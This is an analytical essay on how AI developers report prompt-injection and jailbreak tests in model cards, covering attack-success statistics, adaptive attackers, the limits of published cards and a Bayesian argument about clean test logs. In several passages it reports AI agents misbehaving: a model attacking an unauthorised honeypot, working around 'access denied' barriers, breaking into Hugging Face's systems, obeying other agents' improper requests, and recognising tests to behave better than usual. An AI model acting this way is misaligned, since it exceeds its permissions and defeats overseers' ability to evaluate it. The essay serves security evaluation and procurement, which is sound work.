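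Intervals also help with comparisons. In the Opus 4.6 card, attackers succeeded in 1 of 389 scenarios (0.26%) against an older set of browser safeguards and in 3 (0.77%) against an updated set. The exact intervals, up to about 1.4% for the first and from 0.2% to 2.2% for the second, largely overlap, so the threefold difference is weak evidence that the update increased the risk. Anthropic says the update also cut false alarms in real traffic by a factor of 15, which is a much better reason for choosing between the two sets.

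### Why 2,800 runs can count as 14

All of these intervals assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Opus 5's computer-use test had 2,800 runs in only 14 scenarios. Treating the 15 successful attacks as independent gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.9% for the success rate per attempt, which describes these 14 scenarios fairly well. But the customer will use the agent for other tasks, and for those the relevant sample is the 14 scenarios, with successful attacks in one. The exact interval for the share of breakable scenarios is about 0.2% to 34%.

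Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of runs:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs within a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs from different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 14 scenarios, 200 runs each and a ρ of 0.1, the 2,800 runs give about as much information as 134 independent runs. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 14. Extra runs still help to find rare failures in the existing scenarios, but they can't make up for missing scenarios. A tester who can afford 2,800 runs and wants to know about real use would usually do better with 280 scenarios and 10 runs of each.

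Small numbers of scenarios produce odd results that are easy to misread. Attackers broke 7 of the 14 computer-use scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8 with the probes off and 8 with them on. The probes probably didn't help the attackers, especially since the success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. For Opus 5 without extended thinking, the probes appeared to raise the rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic sensibly dismisses this increase because the difference was one successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

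On an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, the reverse of the pattern in earlier Claude models. The gap amounts to little more than one scenario, which leaves real doubt about whether it reflects a real effect. Anthropic could not investigate why the model failed because Gray Swan does not share the scenarios or the model's outputs, though withholding them also keeps developers from training on the test.

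### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

An uncertainty interval, however carefully calculated, doesn't cover attacks that were missing from the test. A fixed set of attacks is inexpensive, repeatable and useful for comparing models, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. Anthropic warns that a model may do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Its card cites *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on stronger adaptive attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

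Anthropic's own figures show how much a measured attack success rate can depend on the attacker. Its coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an adaptive tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks. On an earlier version of the computer-use test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was 0%, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

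The stronger attacker also changed the comparison between models. Without extended thinking or safeguards, 200 attempts by the original attacker broke 28.6% of scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 7.14% for Opus 4.6, so the newer model looked four times as robust. The stronger attacker broke 85.7% for both models. It did worse against Opus 4.6 only when limited to a single attempt, with a success rate of 20.0%, compared with 35.4% for Opus 4.5.

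Something similar may have happened in coding. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in every condition, yet attacks on the later Opus 5, which resisted them much better in computer use, succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. A better attacker is a more plausible explanation than a worse model, but the Opus 5 card does not include Opus 4.6 in the comparison that would settle it.

Anthropic points out that Shade optimises against the test scenarios themselves, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. The 78.6% is therefore probably too high as an estimate for real use, but it is still a useful warning that the earlier 0% reflected the attacker's limits more than the model's resistance.

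Developers disagree about whether automated systems or humans are better attackers. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the arena from a public attack competition, using scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Both could be right, since a program can try far more variations than a person, while a person may think of an attack that those variations would not include. Each company is also describing a method it has invested in. A careful developer would use both methods and report the budget for each.

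For jailbreaks, the Astra card includes a test of each type. The fixed test consists of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models do badly on it as a result, so the comparison favors Astra. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attacks in its training data, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce that data.

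The second test uses attackers that read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attacks only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n, so the pass rate is one minus the per-attacker success rate. OpenAI reports an improvement here too. This is better evidence of general resistance than a high score on the fixed prompts, because OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and they differ considerably from the ones used in training. Both tests leave out the production classifiers, so they measure the model alone.

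### Tests that have stopped being informative

A test is saturated when recent models all score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because they were saturated. The connectors test had used known attacks and, according to VentureBeat, was the only injection test in the GPT-5.5 card a few months earlier. Anthropic has likewise retired the older Gray Swan benchmark, on which Claude models had been near the top for several releases.

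Retiring a saturated test is usually right, because readers may mistake a perfect score for perfect security. But customers can then no longer tell whether a new model is better than the one they already use. Running the old and new tests once on both models solves this, as Anthropic did when it published results from the original and the stronger computer-use attacker side by side. OpenAI's test of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions may be the next one retired, since Astra resists 99.99% of them.

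The score on OpenAI's injection test with GPT-Red is also close to the maximum, at 99.79%, so the external test in the Astra card is probably more informative. That test is a newer Gray Swan benchmark that builds on its public red-teaming competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It uses attacks that participants wrote against coding, tool-use and computer-use agents, aiming at serious harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments. Using 1,810 of these attacks, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

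The attacks here are already written, so a success rate over 15 attempts does not represent an attacker who learns from failure. A tester can estimate this rate as the probability that a random selection of 15 attacks includes at least one that works. If 2 of a scenario's 40 attacks work, the chance that a selection of 15 misses both is 25/40 × 24/39, or about 38%, so the estimated rate is 62%.

The two tests give different estimates of how much Astra improved. On OpenAI's test, failures fell by a factor of 18. Under the independence formula, Gray Swan's results correspond to a failure rate of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of 3.5. That conversion is rough, but the gap between the two estimates is too wide to ignore. OpenAI trains its models against automated attacks like GPT-Red's and then tests them with GPT-Red, so Astra may have become particularly good at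 resisting that attacker. A buyer should give more weight to Gray Swan's external result, which also shows a good improvement.

Gray Swan measured Astra's 8.5% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% on different sets of attacks, so the figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as secure. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 comes from an earlier set of 1,130 attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, compared with 27.0% on Astra's set. Gray Swan also tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards and Astra with safeguards enabled. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the earlier set, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's on its own set. This suggests that Opus 5 is ahead, but only a test of both models on the same attacks could show by how much.

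Gray Swan picked attacks that worked across several models, which raises the attack success rates above what ordinary attacks would achieve. Participants had written some of these attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that this model's result is not directly comparable with the others.

### From a rate to expected harm

Someone who has to approve an agent wants to know how much damage to expect. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

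expected harm = exposure × attack frequency × success rate × severity

Exposure is the number of outside items the agent reads in a given period, and attack frequency is the share of those items that contain an attack. The success rate is the share of those attacks that succeed, and severity is the average loss per successful attack. The figures below are invented for a company whose email agent reads a million messages a month.

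| Case | Attacks per month | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.21% | €5,000 | €1,050 |
| Older model | 100 | 3.77% | €5,000 | €18,850 |
| Attacks become common | 10,000 | 0.21% | €5,000 | €105,000 |
| Agent can only draft summaries | 100 | 0.21% | €50 | about €10 |

The better model cuts the loss by a factor of 18, but a hundredfold rise in attacks more than cancels the gain. A card gives only the success rate, and only for the attacks and safeguards in the test. The company can measure its exposure by counting its own messages. Attack frequency is much harder to estimate, because most companies don't know how many hidden instructions they receive, and criminals will send more if the attacks start to make money. Severity depends on which accounts the company connects and whether a person has to approve payments.

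The estimate is an average, and actual losses may come in clusters. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.6 card that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If all 100 attacks in a month are copies of one email, nearly all may fail or many may succeed together. A company that could absorb a loss of €1,050 every month might not survive a month in which many succeed.

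For determined attackers who target this company specifically, the calculation uses the per-attacker rate and the number of such attackers instead of the per-attempt rate and the number of malicious messages. The result depends heavily on how many attempts each attacker can make. If the mail system blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, a published rate for 200 attempts is much too high, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

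## What published cards report and leave out

A company estimating the expected harm from an agent will look for the success rate in the developer's published documents, which have improved a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising openness to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul. The card, when published, was six pages long, and Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called its safety information "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. Eighteen months later, the company published 231 pages on a single model. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still test different things in different ways, and a customer can easily use a figure that describes a product quite unlike its own.

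### Three developers compared

The cards for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out within six weeks of each other in September and October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since issued cards for newer models, but these three make a fair comparison because the developers were writing at nearly the same time.

Google published two documents for Argon, a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Google DeepMind, the division that builds the models, says its model cards summarize results and its safety reports give them in full. The blogger thezvi, who reviews the large developers' cards at length, welcomed this arrangement. But the model card is of little use for a security decision because, according to his summary, it mostly lists limits of frontier models in general, such as hallucinations.

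The Anthropic column below includes the Opus 5 card because Anthropic reports the results for Opus 5.5 partly by comparison with Opus 5.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and settings | Jailbreaks; injections in coding, tool use and computer use; scope violations in office software | Injections in coding, computer use and browsing; malicious requests to agents | Injections; jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm |
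| Safeguards | Off for jailbreaks and most scope tests; on for the Gray Swan injection test | Injection results with and without them for Opus 5; agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the extra production safeguards | Capability tests consider the model without mitigations; a separate chapter tests the safeguards |
| Attempts | Average per query on its own injection test; 1, 10 and 15 on Gray Swan's | 200 per scenario in coding and computer use, 10 in browsing (Opus 5) | 15 in Gray Swan's public tracker; the report's summary has attacks resisted "in most test scenarios" |
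| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak prompts | Counts for Opus 5 from which a reader can calculate an interval | thezvi often could not tell what a score meant |
| Outside tests | Gray Swan, on injections | Gray Swan, on injections (Opus 5) | Sections on external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation |
| Stated limits | No failures in a test does not show reliability elsewhere | Resistance to known attacks may not extend to new ones | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching several capability thresholds |
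| Grounds for release | Stronger protections for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity | A separate risk report that rates catastrophic risk from misalignment as low | Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds"; vetted cyber defenders had access first |

Anthropic's documents are the most useful of the three for choosing a browser or coding agent, mainly because they separate the settings and show what the safeguards add. Astra's card is better on scope violations. Google's main strength seems to be its treatment of severe misuse and loss of control, which takes up much of the longer document.

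The grounds for release have little to do with the injection results. OpenAI reports Astra's rate on the Gray Swan test but doesn't say what rate would have been too high, so customers have to set their own limit.

Summaries also hide large differences between results. At the front of the Astra card, OpenAI says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. One of the tests behind this claim involves Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands and can block them. Each run starts just after Auto-review has blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. Another test uses barriers in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Astra saw the barrier and looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations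 had low stakes and that its other controls would plausibly stop many of the attempts. Both results support OpenAI's claim, but a company that relies mainly on file permissions should still give the 19% much more weight.

The office tests in the same card show how much can depend on an instruction. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases and certain messages. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not visibly reduce Astra's data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%, a difference too small to interpret without the number of runs. OpenAI designed these tasks to be adversarial, so the rates are not forecasts for an ordinary office, but they give an idea of how much protection a customer can lose by replacing the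 system prompt.

### Why the scores do not line up

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared how four developers reported on prompt injection and found that each did so differently. The comparison covered the documents current that spring, so it predates the three models above. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported that 31.5% of attack attempts in the browser succeeded without safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one setting, with attacks it already knew, and reported a robustness score of 0.963. Google claimed better resistance for its Gemini 3 models but gave no figure. Meta tested a set of guardrails for its open-weight Llama models on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, where the guardrails cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

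OpenAI's score converts to a failure rate of 3.7%, which puts it on a scale that runs in the same direction as Anthropic's. The two rates still don't show that GPT-5.5 was eight times as hard to hijack as Opus 4.8, because the tests differed. Anthropic's test used professional attackers working against web pages, while OpenAI's covered only connectors. Meta's figure is for its guardrails, which a customer may not install.

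Of the four developers, Anthropic published the highest figure, and VentureBeat counts this in the company's favour. That seems right as a judgment of the disclosure, because a developer that tests harder will publish worse numbers, and customers who rank vendors by headline rate will reward the ones that tested least. But the disclosure doesn't establish that Opus 4.8 was the safest model to buy, since the other three developers published nothing that could show whether their models were safer.

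Scoring a model by how often it passes rather than how often it fails can also make a decline harder to notice. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, about 3.5 percent lower than GPT-5.4's 0.998, but failures rose more than eighteenfold, from 2 to 37 per 1,000. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI published both scores but did not present the change as a regression.

Scores from one developer are often no easier to compare over time. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its new results on difficult safety prompts with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change. For the older models in the new tables, OpenAI tested the latest versions, which may not be the ones it first released. A score for GPT-5.5 in the Astra card can therefore differ from the score in GPT-5.5's own card even if both are correct.

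The injection results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different attacks, so they cannot safely be compared. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the connectors test in April, and the Astra card reports 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the GPT-Red test. The similar scores do not show that resistance to injection stayed the same between the models. Comparisons over time are safe only between models that the developer tested together, under the same conditions, in one table.

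Like its fixed jailbreak prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult safety prompts favours newer models, because OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent average use, so a customer cannot reliably estimate its own errors by multiplying those rates by its number of requests.

Cards also leave a gap when they report only changes in scores. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives safety scores as differences from another model and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. An improvement of two percentage points removes two-thirds of failures if the old failure rate was 3%, but only one-twentieth if it was 40%. To find the old rate, the reader has to search older cards, and may not find it.

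### Corrections and additions to the Astra card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and changed it on three dates that month. The card opens with a log of these changes, which is good practice.

On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter. It explained which tests it had built after training, which matters because the model could not have trained on them. It also expanded the discussion of limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The underlying scores may not have changed, but a careful reader would now draw a weaker conclusion from them.

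The same day, OpenAI also revised a section on "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI renamed the section and made clearer that it measures only the reasoning that the model writes down. It also added examples and removed a chart comparing models, "to reduce confusion". Removing a misleading chart is reasonable, but someone who had already used it to support a decision would want to know what was wrong with it. It would be better to move the chart to an appendix with a note on why readers should disregard it.

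On 22 September, OpenAI overwrote the main text's health scores, which had come from the misconfigured test. It handled the alignment tests differently, leaving the original results in place, adding a note that some of the tests had changed, and putting Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Keeping both sets of results is more helpful. The log lists the date and cause of the change to the health scores but not the old values, so a reader without a copy from early September cannot see how large the error was. Anthropic published both figures when it corrected its BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6.

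OpenAI also used the card to document new products. On 22 September it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added the appendix on dots. Later additions are harder to follow. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists an addendum to the Astra card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, an October update for Sol and Luna, and another addendum for Luna dated 29 October. A customer who uses Luna may therefore have to read the card for a different model first, then several updates.

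A dated correction lets readers see which of their decisions it affects. Suppose that on 10 September a clinic approved Astra because of its health scores and a bank approved it because of its injection results. After the changes of 22 September, the clinic should review its decision, while the bank can see from the log that its evidence is unaffected. Without a log, both would have to compare two long documents line by line, and most organisations would do nothing. Dates also give the developer some protection, because critics can check what it had disclosed on the day of release and what it added later.

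*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, gives one date for each model. Argon's is "Updated 13 October 2026", the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A customer can tell from this date that its saved copy is outdated, but not whether Google fixed a typing error or changed a result.

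The order of publication also matters. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and The Indian Express reported at the time that it was already being released to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October 2026, so these first users probably had to start using the model without it. That may be acceptable for a small group of experts who can ask Google questions directly, but it would be much harder to defend for a general release.

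### Cards for open-weight models

Documentation matters most for open-weight models, because the developer has no control over them once people have downloaded the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models that were most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files. It found that 99.6% had a model card. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2%, and 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer prohibits or restricts.

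The share of models with a use policy depends on whether Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is counted as having one. Alibaba has published a usage policy, but Qwen's cards and licences do not mention it, so the researchers did not count it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and counting them would nearly double the share to about 40%. Leaving them out seems fair, since a user who downloads the model may never learn that the policy exists. The researchers also note that US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no proper notice of.

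Chae and colleagues measured how much the cards cover by searching them for keywords in 12 categories drawn from a NIST risk framework. Information security was the most common category, with at least one keyword in the documentation of 288 models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google models tending to have many keywords and Qwen models few. Within this sample, more popular models were not reliably better documented. All the models studied were among the 500 most popular, so the study can't show whether obscure models are worse.

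Keyword counts measure whether a card mentions a subject, not how well it covers it. Some keywords are also very general. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "synthetic" towards obscene content, and "environment" towards environmental impact. A card could therefore register in four categories with this invented sentence: "The model gained its coding capabilities from synthetic data in a simulated environment." The 75.2% appears to come from the same keyword search, so the share of cards with useful safety information is probably much lower. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections give broad warnings without describing what the developer tested or the conditions under which the model failed.

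One proposed safety card for open-weight models starts with the model's identity, its access to tools, and the conditions the developer expects, such as users who will retrain the model and an absence of monitoring. The next part covers "heritage", meaning the other models that shaped this one. A developer may have trained its model on another model's answers, or used another model to grade it. The new model can then pick up refusal habits or blind spots that nobody tested for. A customer who knows the source model can at least look up its known weaknesses.

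After the model's heritage, the card covers the methods of safety training, including whether people or other models supplied the feedback, and then the model's observed behaviour. The developer would describe how the model responded to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and give the size of the test set, the date and the identity of the grader. The developer would also report how much computing effort it took to strip out the safeguards by retraining. The card ends with known failures, a list of what the developer did not test, and a warning that the results apply only to this release. Anyone who modifies the model should repeat the tests and update the card.

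This template would clearly improve on most existing cards, and its heritage section addresses a problem that even the long cards from closed developers tend to neglect. It is weaker on security testing. Benchmark scores are optional because its designers think a customer learns more from a model's origins. In the section on jailbreaks and prompt injection, a developer can tick a box to state that the model "resists role-play jailbreaks", but there is no field for how many attempts each attacker had. Most of the attacks listed there are things a user might type. The template has no separate entry for instructions hidden in a web page or an email, though these attacks matter most for an agent.

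A more general objection is that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often inform nobody and cost a lot to produce. Chae and colleagues answer that readers of model cards have more expertise than readers of consumer notices. This is true of a software company that builds on a model, but less so of a small business that installs one because a forum recommended it. Chae and colleagues also concede that developers will describe their own models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that host the files. For example, Hugging Face could refuse to list a modified model until its developer had filled in the section on heritage, which would probably be more effective than another voluntary template.

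### What critics object to, and why developers hold back

The most serious complaint in thezvi's review of the Argon report is that Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. He believes Google picked whichever made Argon win, and he found the clearest case in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Some of the switching could be innocent, since a developer may have run a newer test on only one of the older models. Google could remove the suspicion by showing all three models on every test and marking the missing results. Readers can check any card for the same problem by looking at whether the comparison model changes from one table to the next.

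He also objects to the phrase "satisfied required launch thresholds" in the short card. Without the thresholds, the phrase means only that Google was content with the results. A reader cannot tell whether the model passed easily or barely, or whether Google adjusted the threshold after seeing the scores. Google is more candid about dangerous capabilities, but its statements are still hard to use. It says it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching several of its thresholds, including one for help with high-impact cyberattacks. That wording could describe a model just short of a threshold or one whose tests were inconclusive. thezvi, who reads many of these documents, found the table of thresholds confusing.

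Long reports also make security results hard to find. Much of the Argon report deals with catastrophic risks, in a chapter that runs past page 90, and the detailed prompt injection results come well after that, in section 6. A buyer of an email agent has to know what to look for and where. A reader who stops at the summary learns that Argon resisted injections in most test scenarios, which could mean almost any failure rate below half. thezvi was frustrated that so many pages could still leave him with scores he could not interpret.

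Developers would help readers more by adding a one-page table at the front than by shortening the cards, because specialists need the detail and earlier, briefer cards left out even more. The table would have a row for each test, giving the setting, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the result and the page where the details are. Developers already have most of this information, so adding the table should take little work.

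In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that asks developers for information about their models, Google gives a general list of the types of data it trained on and withholds the rest "for security reasons". thezvi thinks the Argon report is vague about safeguards because of trade secrecy. Google lists the kinds it uses, such as classifiers, probes that examine the model's internal activity, and pattern rules like those used to recognise malware, but he would have liked much more detail.

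These reasons justify withholding some kinds of information. An attacker who knew the exact pattern rules could write a request that avoids them, and a competitor could copy a training method. But neither would gain much from learning that a test had 1,000 runs, or that the threshold for launch was a 5% failure rate. Secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding facts like these, and a customer has good reason to ask for them before signing a contract.

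### From a card to a decision to adopt

An organisation that wants to use a model has to work out how far the developer's tests apply to its own situation. For example, a property company might be considering an agent based on Astra that would read emails from suppliers, open the attached invoices and enter payments in the accounting software.

The company should first list the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the actions it may take, then look for the nearest test in the card. OpenAI's office tests are a fairly close match, since they cover email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software, and measure unauthorised transactions. The Gray Swan test, run with OpenAI's safeguards on, also includes attempts to trigger payments through hidden instructions.

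The company then has to find out whether it will get those safeguards. VentureBeat explains that Anthropic's 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser applied to two of Anthropic's own products with all their protections. Customers who used the same model through Anthropic's API did not get those protections. VentureBeat advises customers to have the vendor confirm in writing which figure applies to their set-up, and to treat any setting without a published rate as untested.

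Next comes a list of differences between the tests and the planned use. For the property company, it might look like this:

- The agent will enter payments in accounting software, which is not among the office applications OpenAI names.
- Invoices arrive as scanned attachments, often in Dutch.
- The company has written its own instructions and left out OpenAI's confirmation policy.
- The agent can see tenants' bank details, which a supplier has no reason to receive.

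The company can remove some of these differences without testing. It could restore the confirmation policy and block the agent's access to tenants' records, both of which take much less time than a good security test. It should save testing for the differences it cannot remove, starting with those that could do the most damage.

To test the agent on invoices, the company could set up a copy of its mailbox and a dummy accounting system, then have someone hide false payment orders in a variety of scanned documents and revise the ones that fail. It should decide in advance what result it would accept, because a team that has spent three months on a project will be tempted to accept any result. If 300 attacks on suitably varied invoices all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate for attacks of that kind below about 1%. A company that cannot afford such a test can let the agent draft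 payments and have an employee release them.

Finally, someone has to write the decision down. An invented record for this company could be as short as this:

*Approved on 12 November for reading invoices and drafting payments. An employee releases every payment. Based on the Astra card as updated on 29 September and on our own test of 300 invoices, in which 4 false payments reached the draft stage. No access to tenants' records. Review if OpenAI changes the model or corrects its injection results, or if we connect another tool. Responsible: head of finance.*

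If something goes wrong later, this record shows what the company knew and which risks it accepted. It also stops a limited approval from becoming a general one without anyone noticing.

Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, has built something similar into its software. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes the university's six-month pilot with 300 users. The university had a strong reason to make its own judgments. In December 2024, SURF, the Dutch research and education network, advised against Microsoft 365 Copilot on privacy grounds, although the university's licences already included it.

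All requests to AI models on the platform go through a gateway, a program that checks who may use which model and how much they may spend. Fontys wrote its own card for each model, covering capabilities, limitations, cost, hosting location and risks. Users see a short version when they choose a model and can open the full card. Some models stay hidden until a user gets permission. Claude Sonnet 4 was hidden because it ran only in the US, cost more and came with limited information about how Anthropic had made it. To get access, a student or employee submitted a support ticket stating the intended use and acknowledging the privacy risks. After a review, staff added the person to an approved group, and the gateway blocked everyone else.

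This is a good example of a card that controls something, because the restriction applies whether or not anyone reads the card. Huijts and Suilen report strong adoption and no privacy incidents, but they are assessing a platform they built. They also conclude that the university needed a person or team with authority to decide which models to admit, because existing staff could not take on the job.

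Fontys restricted models mainly on grounds of privacy, cost and transparency. Resistance to attack was not one of the grounds, so a model hosted in Sweden could have been available to all students by default even if it followed every hidden instruction. This matters less for a chat window than for an agent, but Fontys also issued keys that let students and researchers build their own software. For those projects, the university could add a field to its card for the developer's injection tests and ask on the ticket which tools the software will use. It would still have to rely partly on trust, because the gateway records how much people use a model but not the content of their requests, so staff would find it hard to tell whether an approved user had kept to the purpose on the ticket.

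## Why a clean log does not prove a model safe

Suppose the email agent has finished several weeks of security tests. Every transcript is in write-once storage, people have read the flagged runs, and nobody has found a failure. The agent could still fail once customers use it. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card against concluding otherwise from clean test results. It asked readers to weigh an absence of failures against the failures that other tests still found, the signs that Astra recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring.

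A clean log can mislead even when the testers have recorded everything correctly. They may never have tried the situation in which the agent would fail, or the test may have been too short or too easy to provoke a failure. They may not have drawn out everything the model can do. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual, or not written down the reasoning that would have revealed a problem. The grader may have missed a failure in the transcript. Sampling error also remains after any number of clean runs.

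### How much a clean log should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models that look alike before testing would misbehave in use, so each model has a 10% prior probability of being bad. A sound model gives a clean log 99% of the time, so 891 of the 900 sound models pass. If the test is demanding, a bad model gives a clean log only 5% of the time, so 5 of the 100 bad models pass. Of the 896 models that pass, 5 are bad, or about 0.6%.

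Now suppose the bad models usually recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 80% of them pass. There are then 80 bad models among 971 with clean logs, or about 8%. The estimate has hardly moved from 10%, although the logs could look exactly the same in both cases. In general:

P(bad given clean) = P(bad) × P(clean given bad) ÷ [P(bad) × P(clean given bad) + P(sound) × P(clean given sound)]

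Each number in the example rests on an assumption. The 10% is a judgment made before the test, and a developer whose recent models have misbehaved should start higher. With a prior of 30%, a clean log from the weaker test would still leave a 26% chance that the model is bad. The 99% depends on someone checking the flagged runs, because an automatic grader with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag at least one run in almost every long log. The 5% applies if the test includes the situations in which a bad model would misbehave, the model acts as it would in use, and the grader detects the misbehavior. The 80% applies if at least one of those conditions usually fails.

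Dividing models into bad and sound is also a simplification, since a real model may handle email reliably but take dangerous risks with a database. But the example shows why it is important to ask how likely a bad model would have been to pass, a probability that developers almost never estimate.

### Situations that nobody tested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test used hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest of these problems. It planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into but that the model had no permission to attack. Testers call this kind of bait a honeypot, and a model that keeps failing at the real problem has a strong reason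 to take it.

With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked the honeypot, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. That low success rate makes the result more impressive, because a model that can solve the problem honestly has little to gain by cheating.

OpenAI's launch page reported the result as 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol, perhaps at a different reasoning setting, and told customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. The card, however, says the test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it involves two planted services during unusually difficult hacking challenges. In a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute, also on hard hacking problems, Astra attacked targets outside its scope.

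Testers can also know of a behaviour before they have a way to measure it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began testing whether its agents seek out other agents and follow their instructions. In one test, a browsing agent could reach a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as disclosing private information. Sol followed these requests in 52% of runs and Astra in 0%. OpenAI had also noticed that agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding agent, communicated with each other, but none of the published measurements captures this. A customer who runs several agents side by side would therefore learn nothing about that behaviour from Astra's result.

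One remedy is to build tests after training ends, as OpenAI did for the Auto-review test and the one with "access denied" errors. The honeypot test is less separate from training. OpenAI did not build training environments to match it, but training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test measures whether the model also avoids them in new situations. A new test can still miss a new kind of failure, because its designers mostly think of failures they have already seen. It also becomes less useful once the developer trains later models with its results in mind.

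### Replaying real work

Another way to find untested situations is to take them from work people have given to a model. OpenAI piloted this before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model replace the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically.

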